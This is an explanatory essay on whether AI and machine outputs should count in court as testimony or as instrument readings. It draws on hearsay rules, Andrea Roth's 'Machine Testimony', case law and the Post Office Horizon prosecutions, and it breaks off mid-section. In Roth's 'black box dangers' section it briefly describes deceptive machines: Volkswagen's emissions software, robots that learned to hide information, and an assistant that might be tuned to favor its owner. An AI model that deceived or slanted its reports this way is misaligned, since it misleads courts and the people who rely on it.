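# Should statements by AI systems be treated as testimony or as instrument output?

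## What counts as testimony and what counts as an instrument reading

People learn about events they did not see mainly from other people's accounts or from devices. The law of evidence, which governs what a judge or jury may consider, provides safeguards against lying and error in a person's account, while the main test for a device is whether it works. An AI system does not fit easily into either category. It is a device, but its output may be a sentence like one a witness would say, and perhaps nobody wrote or checked that sentence before it appeared.

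An "AI statement" is any output of an AI system that indicates something is true, whether a sentence, a score or a declared match. Treating an AI statement as testimony means taking it as a source's word and giving it as much weight as the source's credibility warrants. Treating it as instrument output means relying on it because someone has shown that the device works, without anyone vouching for the particular result. The choice determines what the party relying on the statement must prove and how the other side may challenge it. It also affects who is responsible if the statement is false.

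In an invented case, a grey car and a blue car collide at a junction with traffic lights, and the blue car's driver sues the other driver. Three items of evidence indicate that the grey car ran a red light. A bystander told a police officer at the scene that it had. The traffic signal's log shows that the light facing the grey car turned red three seconds before a sensor in the road registered a car crossing the stop line. When the blue car's driver asked the blue car's AI assistant what had happened, it replied that the grey car had entered the junction on red. By the time of the trial, the bystander has moved abroad.

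### Hearsay and the dangers of a human report

In a US federal court, the rule against hearsay can apply to the bystander's words. Federal Rule of Evidence 801 defines hearsay as an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. The current wording, given in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, defines a "statement" as "a person's oral assertion, written assertion, or nonverbal conduct", provided the person meant it as an assertion, and a "declarant" as the person who made the statement. If the officer testifies to what the bystander said in order to prove that the grey car ran the light, the bystander's words are hearsay and the bystander is the declarant. If she repeats them only to explain why she questioned the grey car's driver, the rule does not apply, because their truth is not at issue.

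Read literally, the definition leaves out both the log and the assistant, since neither is a person. The drafters' notes, printed with the rule in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), add that "nothing is an assertion unless intended to be one." Where that intention is in doubt, the notes put the burden on the party who claims it existed, and they resolve unclear cases in favor of admitting the evidence. A lawyer who wanted to call the assistant's reply hearsay would therefore have to overcome the "person" requirement and show an intention to assert. Falling outside the definition removes one ground for excluding the reply, but it does not make the reply reliable.

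The rule exists because a human report can go wrong in ways the listener cannot see. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the declarant might be lying, might have misperceived the event, might misremember it, or might use words that the listener misunderstands. The bystander may be a friend of the blue car's driver. She may have looked at the wrong signal, filled a gap in her memory from what other people said afterwards, or said "he went straight through" and meant the other car.

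In *Williamson*, for example, police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris told a federal agent that a Cuban had supplied it, along with a note with instructions to leave it in a dumpster. When the agent began arranging a supervised delivery, Harris admitted that he had lied about this and gave a new account in which the drugs' owner, Williamson, had been driving just ahead of him. Harris then refused to testify at Williamson's trial, and the judge let the agent tell the jury what Harris had said. The defense had no chance to question Harris in front of the jury about either version. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. It held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, not the accompanying remarks about other people.

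A trial meets the dangers with three conditions. The witness speaks under oath, in the presence of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination, which is questioning by the opposing side. The drafters of the federal rules thought the oath was perhaps less effective than it had once been. They reported, as a traditional belief, that a witness's demeanor gives valuable clues, and they described their confidence in cross-examination as a "belief, or perhaps hope". They also did not want to exclude every statement that falls short of the three conditions, since some are better evidence than what witnesses say in court. The rules therefore include a long list of exceptions, one of which might admit the bystander's words if she spoke while still under the shock of the crash.

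Of the three safeguards, American law now relies most on cross-examination, which requires someone to question. Until recently, when a witness's earlier statement contradicted the witness's testimony, a federal jury could generally treat the earlier statement as proof of what it said only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed that condition, effective December 1. According to a draft note to the amendment, which the American Association for Justice (2024) reproduced, cross-examining the witness under oath later is enough to allay the concerns behind the hearsay rule.

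### Three senses of "testimony"

Arguments about AI go wrong when "testimony" changes meaning partway through. In ordinary legal usage, testimony is the evidence a witness gives, normally under oath. The bystander has given no testimony in this sense, because she never came to court, and neither the log nor the assistant has given any.

In U.S. constitutional law, "testimonial" has a narrower meaning. The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against them, and courts apply that right to out-of-court statements that are "testimonial", meaning roughly that someone made them for use in a prosecution. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court separated the question of whether a statement is testimonial from the question of whether it is hearsay. The National Association for Public Defense explains in its account of the ruling that the confrontation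 right bars only statements that are testimonial and that a party offers for their truth, and that whether a statement is testimonial depends on the principal reason for making it and its relation to a future criminal proceeding. The bystander's account is far more likely to be testimonial if given to an officer who is gathering evidence than if shouted to a friend. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Franklin v. New York* (2025) that the case law continues to "confound courts, attorneys, and commentators". The right does not apply in the collision suit, which is civil, but it would apply if the state prosecuted the grey car's driver.

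Philosophers use the word much more widely. According to the book chapter *Testimony*, they use it for gaining knowledge or belief by understanding and believing what others say or write, whether in court, a newspaper or a textbook. In this sense, the bystander testified as soon as she spoke to the officer. They disagree about where the boundary lies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main proposals. The simplest equates testifying with asserting. C. A. J. Coady's stricter account requires that the statement be evidence and that the speaker offer it as evidence, that the speaker have the competence or credentials to state the matter truly, and that the audience need evidence on some unresolved question. Critics reply that a wildly unreliable speaker still testifies, even though the words are evidence of nothing.

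Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two senses of testimony. In the first, a speaker testifies by reasonably intending an act of communication to convey information. In the second, an act of communication is testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. The blue car's driver can reasonably take the assistant's reply as information about the crash, so the second sense might apply without any inquiry into what the assistant intended, though one would still have to grant that a machine performs acts of communication.

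How much trust testimony deserves by default is a separate dispute. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason for doubt. If AI statements were testimony, a non-reductionist would seem to owe them the same default trust in daily life. In a courtroom, the same label would instead bring suspicion and safeguards. Calling an AI statement testimony therefore does not by itself imply that it should be treated more generously or more strictly.

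Another way to draw the line is by how listeners behave. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) borrows from Miranda Fricker and Edward Craig a distinction between informants, whose statements people engage with as testimony, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. It argues that people already treat AI systems as informants on matters of fact. That seems to describe accurately how people use chatbots, but it does not settle how people ought to treat them, which is what a court has to decide.

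### What a court asks before it admits an item

Evidence lawyers draw a similar contrast between testimony and physical evidence. The law professor Andrea Roth explains it in *Machine Testimony* (2017) with the example of a bloodstained knife. Once witnesses have linked the knife to the defendant, jurors can examine it and judge for themselves what its physical properties show. With a report, they can observe and reason without error and still reach a false conclusion, because the source should not have been believed. The signal log has features of both. It is an object like the knife, and nobody swears to its contents, but jurors cannot tell from examining the printout whether the clock was slow.

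Physical and documentary items need authentication, which means the party offering an item must show that it is what they say it is. For the log, they must show that the printout came from the controller at that junction on that day. They need only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. Rule 901(b)(9) lists one approved method: "Evidence describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011). X-rays are the traditional example, and the treatise section *Process or System* adds computer-generated documents and surveillance photographs. In the collision case, a city engineer might describe how the controller records each change of the lights and how often a technician checks the clock.

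Rule 901(b)(9) is odd because it conflates where the printout came from with whether the controller got the time right, and a genuine log can be wrong. The rule may also be used less often than its wording suggests. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026) reports a search of federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. Only nineteen dealt with authentication under the provision, and in only two of those had the party offering the evidence used it. Most of the nineteen concerned phones, computers and tracking devices, and none concerned a simple instrument such as a scale. Written opinions mainly record what the parties disputed, so the count would not include routine, uncontested uses.

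Expert witnesses, including those who rely on AI systems, face a stricter test under Rule 702. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments to the federal rules, sees a gap when AI output is introduced without an expert. Its example is a face-recognition result presented to the jury by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. The blue car's driver is in the same position, because he can repeat the assistant's reply but can't usefully explain why it gave that reply.

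### Three kinds of AI statement

Whether a court should treat machine output as testimony or as an instrument reading depends largely on the kind of output. The simplest kind is a measurement. A breath tester measures the alcohol concentration in a sample of breath, and a technician can check the device against a sample of known strength. Few people would call a breath tester AI, but the idea that machine output is a reading is modelled on devices like it. The signal log is also a measurement.

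Some software makes inferences that go beyond measurement, and its results are harder to check. DNA-mixture software takes a sample containing genetic material from several people and calculates how strongly it points to a given suspect. Face-recognition software compares images and proposes a match. Roth points out that a DNA program might rarely include an innocent person by mistake and still give match statistics that are wrong by orders of magnitude, and that there is no known true value to compare a match statistic with. Validation studies often test the software under ideal conditions, but investigators use it for the degraded or complicated samples that human analysts find hardest. Competing programs have reached different conclusions on the same evidence.

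Other AI outputs are sentences in ordinary language, such as a chatbot's answer about a filing deadline or a software agent's report that it ran the tests and they passed. A post from Pace University's Haub School of Law distinguishes these from breath readings, GPS data and security logs, which it regards as passive recordings, and stresses how conversational and human the newer outputs sound. They do sound human, but the greater difficulty seems to be that a sentence can be based on a measurement, an inference, or neither, and its wording does not show which. The assistant's reply could be worded the same way whether it came from a camera frame that plainly shows the red light, from an inference based on the cross traffic starting to move, or from a language model generating a plausible account of the crash with no sensor data.

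A machine can also just relay a person's words. If the assistant had played back a note that the driver had dictated, the statement would be the driver's, and the ordinary hearsay rules would cover it. Roth calls a machine in this role a conduit.

### Five views and four questions

Lawyers and scholars hold five views on evidence like the assistant's reply. The first treats the reply as an instrument reading, like the signal log, and would admit it once someone has shown that the system works. Roth treats the machine as a source whose credibility the other side must be able to test, because its claims can mislead in ways she calls black box dangers. A third view would hold the reply to the standard for expert evidence, as if it were an accident investigator's opinion. A fourth would count AI statements as hearsay, despite the word "person" in Rule 801, and exclude the reply unless an exception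 applied. The fifth concerns only criminal trials. If the state prosecuted the grey car's driver on the basis of the reply, a person close enough to the system would have to testify and answer for it.

Whether an AI system's statements count as testimony or as instrument readings depends on four questions. The first is whether the system asserts anything or only produces words that people read as assertions. The second is whether cross-examining it could expose a mistake. The third is what could assure its honesty, since honesty means saying what one believes, and an oath works on someone who minds breaking it. The fourth is who answers for a false statement: the company that built the assistant, the driver who relied on it, or nobody.

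## The view that machine output is an instrument reading

Most courts that have ruled on machine output treat it the way they would treat the traffic signal's log in the collision case. Hearsay law governs what people say out of court, and a machine is not a person, so its output cannot be hearsay. The proponent only has to authenticate the output, which for a device usually means showing that it works. In American criminal trials, the confrontation right does not apply either, because courts that take this view also hold that the right covers only hearsay.

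The view developed in cases about telephone exchanges, laboratory instruments and cameras. Part of its reasoning depends on the wording of the hearsay rule and would apply to any machine. The rest depends on what those machines were like, and may not apply to a system that draws conclusions or writes sentences.

### From a traced call to a pin on a map

In *State v. Armstead* (1983), the defendant argued that a printout from a telephone company's computer, which had recorded where a series of obscene calls came from, was hearsay. The Louisiana Supreme Court disagreed because the computer had recorded the connections automatically, without anyone entering the information. The court reasoned that the hearsay rule guards against people who misstate things, knowingly or not, when nobody can question them about it. In the court's view, a machine cannot consciously misrepresent anything, and there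 is a risk of wrong data only if the machine is malfunctioning. The claim about malfunction assumes that a machine working as its makers built it gives correct output, which is plausible for a call trace but much less so for software that estimates or infers.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the government prosecuted Dwonne Washington for driving under the influence. Three laboratory technicians tested his blood for alcohol and the drug PCP using a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample. The laboratory's director interpreted the printouts for the court, but the technicians did not testify. A divided panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no violation of Washington's right to confront the witnesses against him. The majority reasoned that the technicians knew what was in the blood only from the machine, so the evidence against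 Washington was the machine's output, and questioning the technicians could not have tested it.

Judge M. Blane Michael dissented because he regarded data that a machine produces with a technician's help as the technician's own statement, made in this case for a prosecution. His view has some force because a chromatograph analyzes whatever someone puts into it. The printout was evidence against Washington only if the technicians had loaded the right sample, kept it clean and run the instrument correctly. The judges disagreed about how much of a result to credit to the machine when it also depends on a handler's care, and the majority left questions about that care to the rules on authentication.

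A year later, the Eleventh Circuit took the majority's side in *United States v. Lamons*. Joseph Lamons was a flight attendant on trial over a telephoned bomb threat against one of his airline's flights, and the prosecution offered a disc of billing data that linked the call to his phone. People had programmed the phone company's equipment, and someone had later copied the data onto the disc, but no human took part when the equipment recorded the call. The court preferred authentication to cross-examination because questioning the people who look after a machine reveals little about whether it got a fact right, while evidence about the process reveals more.

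*People v. Goldsmith* (2014) comes closest to the collision case. An automated camera system in Inglewood, California, photographed and filmed Carmen Goldsmith's car at a junction and printed on the images the date, the time and how long the light had been red. Goldsmith argued that the printed data were hearsay and that someone from the company behind the system should have testified. The California Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that the data were not hearsay because no person had made a statement, and that a police investigator's description of how the system worked was enough to authenticate the images. The court also relied on California statutes that presume a printout accurately shows what the computer holds, though they don't presume that the data are true.

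Judge Alex Kozinski (2015) stated the view most plainly in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, a Ninth Circuit decision. Border Patrol agents had arrested Lizarraga-Tirado at night in a remote area near the Mexican border, and the government charged him with illegally re-entering the country. He testified that he had still been in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions, and that the agents must have crossed the border by accident. One agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device. The government showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital "tack", labelled with those coordinates, north of the border.

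Kozinski reasoned that a satellite image, like a photograph, shows a scene and asserts nothing, but that labelled markers make "clear assertions": a dot with a town's name beside it asserts that the town is there. If a person had placed and labelled the tack by hand, it would have been "classic hearsay", like an X that someone draws on a paper map to mark treasure. The trial record did not show how the tack had got there, so the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack. They then took judicial notice (accepted without further evidence, as beyond reasonable question) that the program had placed it. Because the hearsay rule covers only assertions made by a person, the program's assertion was not a "statement" that the rule could exclude. Kozinski counted five other federal appeals courts that had reached the same conclusion about machine statements.

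This argument differs from the one in *Armstead*, where the Louisiana court thought the printout did not raise the concerns behind the hearsay rule. Kozinski conceded that the tack asserted something and would have been hearsay coming from a human, so his argument depends entirely on the definition of hearsay, which covers only statements by people.

Kozinski treated malfunction, inconsistent results and tampering as matters of authentication. If a party objects on that ground, the proponent must show that the machine is reliable and correctly calibrated and that the data entered were accurate. A Google Earth programmer or frequent user could testify to the program's reliability, or the judge could again take judicial notice. None of this happened, because the defense had objected only on hearsay grounds. The defense could ask the agent how she had recorded the coordinates, but she had not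 made the image or the tack, and no other witness testified about where they came from. Entering the coordinates again showed that Google Earth places the tack automatically, but not that the handheld device had been right that night or that the program drew the border in the right place. The border's position mattered because the tack incriminated Lizarraga-Tirado only by being on the wrong side of it.

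### Stored records and generated records

Lawyers distinguish records that a computer stores from records that it generates. If a clerk types that a customer paid £40, a later printout repeats the clerk's assertion, so the hearsay rules apply to it as they would to a paper ledger, though an exception for business records often makes it admissible. A telephone exchange, by contrast, generates a record of when a call began without anyone entering the time. One document can contain both kinds of record, such as an email with a message written by a person and a timestamp added by a server.

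The usual test is whether a human supplied the fact the record is offered to prove. Kozinski used it to distinguish a map pin placed by hand from one placed automatically, and it works well there. It works less well when a machine calculates a new fact using assumptions that people chose. In *Jianniney v. State* (2008), for example, the Delaware Supreme Court excluded driving estimates from the website MapQuest as hearsay. Roth cites the ruling as an example of courts treating a human as the true declarant behind a machine's output.

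*Jianniney* is hard to reconcile with the Google Earth case, because nobody at MapQuest worked out that particular drive, just as nobody at Google placed that particular tack. But anyone can check whether a tack sits on its coordinates, whereas an estimate of driving time depends on assumptions about speed and traffic that a printout alone may not reveal. A party who disputes the estimate may reasonably want to question whoever chose those assumptions. The Delaware ruling looks weak as a reading of the word "person", but it addresses this concern, which the majority approach overlooks.

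Under the majority approach, the AI assistant's reply in the collision case is a generated record, because the blue car's driver asked a question and supplied no fact about the light. A language model's answer can mix the two kinds of record, with one clause taken from the user's message and another from a camera.

### The English line

An English court reached a similar position in *The Statue of Liberty* (1968), a case about a collision between the ship of that name and another vessel in the Thames estuary. One side offered a film of radar echoes that a shore station had recorded automatically. Sir Jocelyn Simon admitted the film as real evidence, meaning something the court may examine for itself. He saw no reason to treat it differently from a photograph merely because a mechanism had replaced a human observer.

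*Castle v Cross* (1984) concerned a breath-testing machine that had printed a record of a motorist's failure to give enough breath. The High Court held that the printout was not hearsay. It also relied on a presumption, absent from the American cases, that a mechanical instrument was in working order at the time unless there is evidence to the contrary. An English proponent therefore did not have to begin by showing that the machine worked, which an American proponent must do if the other side raises an authentication objection.

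Parliament later put part of this into statute. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Guide to the Criminal Procedure Amendment Rules 2025* (2025) quotes the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which defines hearsay as "a statement not made in oral evidence in the proceedings" and a statement as a representation of fact or opinion. The Act also requires that a person made the representation, which excludes a machine's own output. Under section 129, if a machine's output depends for its accuracy on information a person supplied, a criminal court may not use it to prove a fact unless someone proves that the information was accurate. If a till multiplies a price by the number of items that a cashier keys in, the prosecution must prove that the cashier keyed in the right number. But section 129 expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated, so the prosecution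 may be able to rely on that presumption for the till's multiplication.

### Why a reading may be better than a witness

Some dangers of human reports do not arise with machines. Roth, who rejects the instrument view for many machines, still accepts that a machine has no dishonest character and does not lose its memory, and that the move from human to machine proof has on the whole made fact-finding more accurate and objective. The instrument view is attractive in a case like the Lizarraga-Tirado trial, where a GPS device with no stake in the result had recorded a position that night. Without that reading, the jury would have had to choose between the agents' certainty about where they had stood in the dark and the word of a defendant who faced conviction.

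Machine output can also be tested by running the machine again. No witness can offer an equivalent test, because the bystander at the junction cannot watch the crash again. A laboratory can run a second portion of blood, or a sample of known strength, through the same chromatograph. The Ninth Circuit's judges could check how the tack had appeared by making another one. Where an opponent can rerun the machine, that is probably a better test than cross-examining a technician who remembers nothing about one sample among hundreds. This argument assumes that the opponent has access to the machine and that the machine gives the same answer twice, and neither is certain with a chatbot.

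The view also saves expense, because courts deal every day with breath tests, phone records and bank data that nobody seriously disputes. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee writes the procedural rules for criminal courts in England and Wales. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of making someone prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly.

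How well this view protects an opponent depends on how seriously courts take authentication, and American courts vary. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examined nineteen federal opinions, seven of which treated the evidence as inadmissible. In one case, a federal court in Mississippi refused to accept location data from a UPS truck on certificates alone, because they did not address the system's accuracy. But thirteen of the nineteen opinions also discussed authentication by a witness with knowledge, which requires the witness to confirm what the item is but does not require evidence that the device gives accurate results. A proponent who takes this route may avoid the inquiry into reliability that Kozinski described. Proposed federal Rule 707 would close this gap for AI output.

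### The Horizon prosecutions

The British Post Office prosecutions are a hard case for the instrument view. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, entered their transactions into Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, often attributed the shortfall to theft or false accounting. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There were 90 convictions in the preceding eleven years, the vast majority of them also after Horizon was first used in 1996.

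English law once required more of a party who relied on a computer. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, as set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless the proponent showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. From 2000 the courts applied a common-law presumption that the computer had been working correctly. The opponent can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may not have been functioning correctly, and the proponent must then prove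 that it was.

Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for some sixteen years, told the House of Lords that the repeal happened partly because the Post Office wanted easier prosecutions (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). One of the Law Commission's own reasons was that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by incorrect data entry. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the commission's conclusions incorrect, and for Horizon they plainly were. A shortfall created by a software fault looks exactly like one created by theft. Section 129 would not have caught the fault either, since a subpostmaster could have entered every transaction correctly and still ended the month short.

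More than 500 subpostmasters had to sue the Post Office to establish this. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon could create apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. The early version was not remotely robust, although the version in use by the time of the trial was much better. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Horizon had therefore malfunctioned and was open to tampering, two of the three dangers that Kozinski left to the rules on authentication.

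In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 criminal convictions before it. Those 39 prosecutions had depended on Horizon's data being reliable, and the Post Office had neither properly investigated the system's reliability nor told the defendants what it knew about the faults. The court held that the defendants could not have had fair trials and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to justice. It upheld the other three convictions because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to them. Parliament then quashed the convictions in the remaining cases without individual appeals, through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024.

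Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords in February 2026 about a postmistress from Northumberland who had just received the letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, even though section 69 was still in force. Its condition was easy to meet in practice. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords had allowed a store detective with no computer expertise to satisfy it by testifying that the shop's tills had been working without trouble. A Post Office manager could have said the same about Horizon in good faith. Putting the burden of proof on the party offering the evidence helps only if courts require more than an ordinary user's impression that the system was working.

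### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It proposed to confine any reform to evidence that software generates, including output from AI and algorithms, and gave accounting programs like Horizon and automated fraud detection as examples. Material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts, would be left out. American courts use much the same distinction to exempt computer-generated records from the hearsay rule, whereas the ministry would use it to decide which evidence needs more scrutiny. Treating breathalyser readouts as merely recorded is debatable, since a breath tester also calculates its result, but it would spare the courts many routine disputes about drink-driving.

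Members of the Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment in February to bring back section 69. She withdrew it and offered a less demanding scheme in March. Computer evidence would be admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable, and the common-law presumption would end. This would have met most of the worry about cost, because an undisputed phone record would have needed no proof. As Parallel Parliament records, Arbuthnot observed that criminal courts in France and Germany had "not ground to a halt". He cited a letter from the minister, Baroness Levitt, which explained that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires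 systems to meet formal test protocols.

Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too. Arbuthnot had left a meeting with Levitt believing that the government would instead act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, an approach Baroness Kidron called a "quick fix" in the same debate. On 1 May 2026, the rule committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The drafts concern hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, and are meant to make parties comply with conditions already in the 2003 Act, including section 129. That would help where a prosecutor has never proved the accuracy of what people typed in, but it would not have helped a subpostmaster who entered correct figures into faulty software.

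The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, did not include even that modest change and left the part on hearsay as it was. In September the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses in due course. The presumption that harmed the subpostmasters remains in force, although their convictions have been quashed.

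### Whether the classification was to blame

Arbuthnot's first argument in the February debate was that computer evidence is hearsay, so presuming it reliable compounds the error of admitting it. Under the 2003 Act, this is wrong for figures that the computer itself works out. Defenders of the instrument view also reply, more substantially, that the Horizon prosecutions went wrong over disclosure, the prosecutor's duty to hand over material that might help the accused. *Hamilton* supports them, because the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions over what the Post Office had failed to investigate and reveal, and its reasoning did not depend on whether Horizon's figures were testimony or readings. Harris (2025), writing for the law firm Olliers, similarly attributes the difficulty of rebutting the presumption to the failure to investigate properly. The government has also promised action on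 disclosure. In July 2026 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, committed it to better technology, clearer guidance and a more intensive disclosure regime for complex cases (*Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services*, 2026).

The 2010 trial of Seema Misra also supports the defenders' case. She contested the theft charge and blamed Horizon. An expert testified for her about possible faults in the system, and a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution and was cross-examined. The jury convicted her even though a human witness had answered questions about the machine. Her lawyers could not ask the engineer about faults that nobody had disclosed to them. Other subpostmasters pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the Horizon figures in their cases under any rule.

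Still, disclosure and the presumption are difficult to separate. A prosecutor who need not prove that a system works has little reason to look for its faults. The accused has to point to a fault before the burden shifts, but the prosecutor or the supplier holds the error logs. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* objects that evidence to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the system. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the head of the Law Society of England and Wales believes the presumption contributed to the miscarriages of justice. On this evidence, Horizon is a strong objection to presuming that a computer works but only a weak one to calling its output a reading. Kozinski's version of the view, which makes the proponent prove reliability when the opponent objects, withstands this evidence better than the English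 one.

This view has a remaining weakness that better disclosure alone does not fix. Proof that a system works usually shows only that it works most of the time, and Horizon did work most of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that software produces 10,000 branch accounts a month and wrongly reports a shortfall in one of every thousand. It is right 99.9 percent of the time, and any regular user would honestly vouch for it. Suppose also that someone really has taken money in ten branches. The software then reports about twenty shortfalls that month, ten real and ten false, and investigators look only at those twenty. The system is therefore wrong in half the cases where they accuse someone. A court cannot use evidence of general accuracy to determine which half a defendant is in, so someone has to examine how the system arrived at the figure in that defendant's case.

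## The view that a machine is a source whose credibility must be tested

In the collision case, the grey car's driver needs to know how the AI assistant reached its answer about the red light, and evidence that the assistant is usually right does not show this. Roth's proposal in *Machine Testimony* is meant for someone in his position. When a party offers the assistant's reply to prove that the light was red, jurors cannot check the claim by examining the reply, so they have to decide whether to believe its source. Roth argues that machines can mislead, as people can, but for different reasons, and therefore need credibility tests designed for them.

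The argument does not require the machine to be a person or to think. Roth accepts that machines cannot intend to lie. Roth treats "machine credibility" as a legal construct that should be adopted because it would make verdicts more accurate.

### The black box dangers

Roth's black box dangers correspond roughly to the hearsay dangers of lying, unclear speech and faulty perception. The counterpart to lying is falsehood by design. Volkswagen engineers, for example, wrote covert software that made diesel cars report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. The software worked as intended, contrary to the Louisiana court's assumption in *Armstead* that only a malfunctioning machine gives wrong data. A machine can also learn to mislead without anyone programming it to. In an experiment that Roth cites, "hungry" robots learned to suppress information that would have led other robots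 to a food source.

Output can also be correct but unclear. Roth imagines an eyewitness who tells the police he is "damn sure" about a suspect and means about 80 percent, while the jury takes him to mean 99. Software creates the same problem when its designers choose a threshold that jurors don't know about. STRmix, a program that interprets DNA mixtures, produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. Its creator testified to treating any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as "inconclusive". A juror who heard that word would probably not guess that the evidence could be 900 times more probable if the suspect contributed.

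Faulty analysis is the broadest category of problem. A coding mistake in a DNA program in Queensland changed the match statistics in several cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten. A working breath tester can register alcohol left in the mouth as alcohol from the lungs if an officer runs the test too soon after the suspect vomits. Systems that learn from examples can pick up false patterns. Roth imagines a surveillance program that infers from 300 street encounters that people who shake hands three times in a row are dealing drugs.

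The assistant's reply could have any of these problems. The assistant's maker might have tuned it to favor the car's owner, it might have said "on red" without mentioning that its estimate was 60 percent, or the camera might have picked up the signal for another lane.

### Which outputs depend on credibility

Some machine evidence does not require jurors to believe a machine. A conduit, such as an email program, only passes on a person's words. Other machines are tools that help a person observe or test something. A laser that reveals a fingerprint and a machine that copies a trace of DNA millions of times make no claims, so jurors have to trust only the examiner. A party may also offer output for a purpose other than its truth, such as using a printout to show that the printer had ink.

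Other outputs do depend on the machine's credibility. Roth includes photographs and film, simple instruments such as thermometers, records that business computers generate, devices and software made for litigation or law enforcement, and complex systems such as Google Earth. Roth does not want equal scrutiny for all of them. Courts can accept most thermometer readings with little inquiry because the device is simple, its workings are visible, and nobody built it for litigation. Simplicity does not always justify light scrutiny, though. Roth cites simulated trials in which changing the camera perspective on a videotaped confession altered the verdicts.

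Whether a program's output needs a credibility test depends on how a party uses it, so even a very opaque program can produce evidence that needs none. Some cases are hard to classify. A voicemail transcription service is mostly a conduit for the speaker's words, but it may get them wrong when the speaker has a heavy accent. A chatbot's summary of a witness's dictated statement would be hard to classify for a similar reason, since it could add or omit something important.

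### Why the programmer is not the sole speaker

Roth rejects attributing a machine's statement to its programmer, which a defendant might prefer because the hearsay rule could then exclude the statement unless the programmer testified. Someone who designs a machine to observe events has not observed those events, and nobody at the assistant's maker saw the collision. Programmers also often cannot predict what a complex program will do, especially one that learns from data.

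Roth compares the programmer with an expert witness's doctoral adviser. The adviser influenced the expert's opinion and may share responsibility for it, but courts do not treat the opinion as the adviser's or require the adviser to testify. Evidence scholars call this "distributed cognition", meaning that several people, or people and machines, together produce a conclusion. Roth acknowledges that the comparison is limited because most machines cannot decide how far to trust their programmers, as a human expert can with an adviser. Jurors may therefore need to hear from a programmer more often than from an adviser.

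On this view, a court should call the programmer when jurors need help to see what might have gone wrong, but it should not assume that this testimony is enough. Roth warns that a human expert who merely repeats a machine's result can create a "veneer of scrutiny" when nobody has examined the machine.

### The safeguards

The prosecution of Nick Hillary illustrates the problem Roth wants to solve. In 2011 someone strangled a twelve-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Hillary, a former soccer coach who had dated the boy's mother. His DNA matched none of the samples they compared it with, but analysts could not tell whether he had contributed to a mixture under the boy's fingernail. Police sent the data to the creator of a program called TrueAllele, which found no statistical support for a match. A new district attorney then had the data analyzed with STRmix, which, by Roth's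 account, rated Hillary 300,000 times more likely to be a contributor than someone picked at random.

Courts in many places had accepted both programs as reliable. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the state laboratory had not completed the validation studies that New York required, not because the programs disagreed. The trial ended in an acquittal. If both results had reached a jury, the usual reliability tests would have done little to help jurors choose between them.

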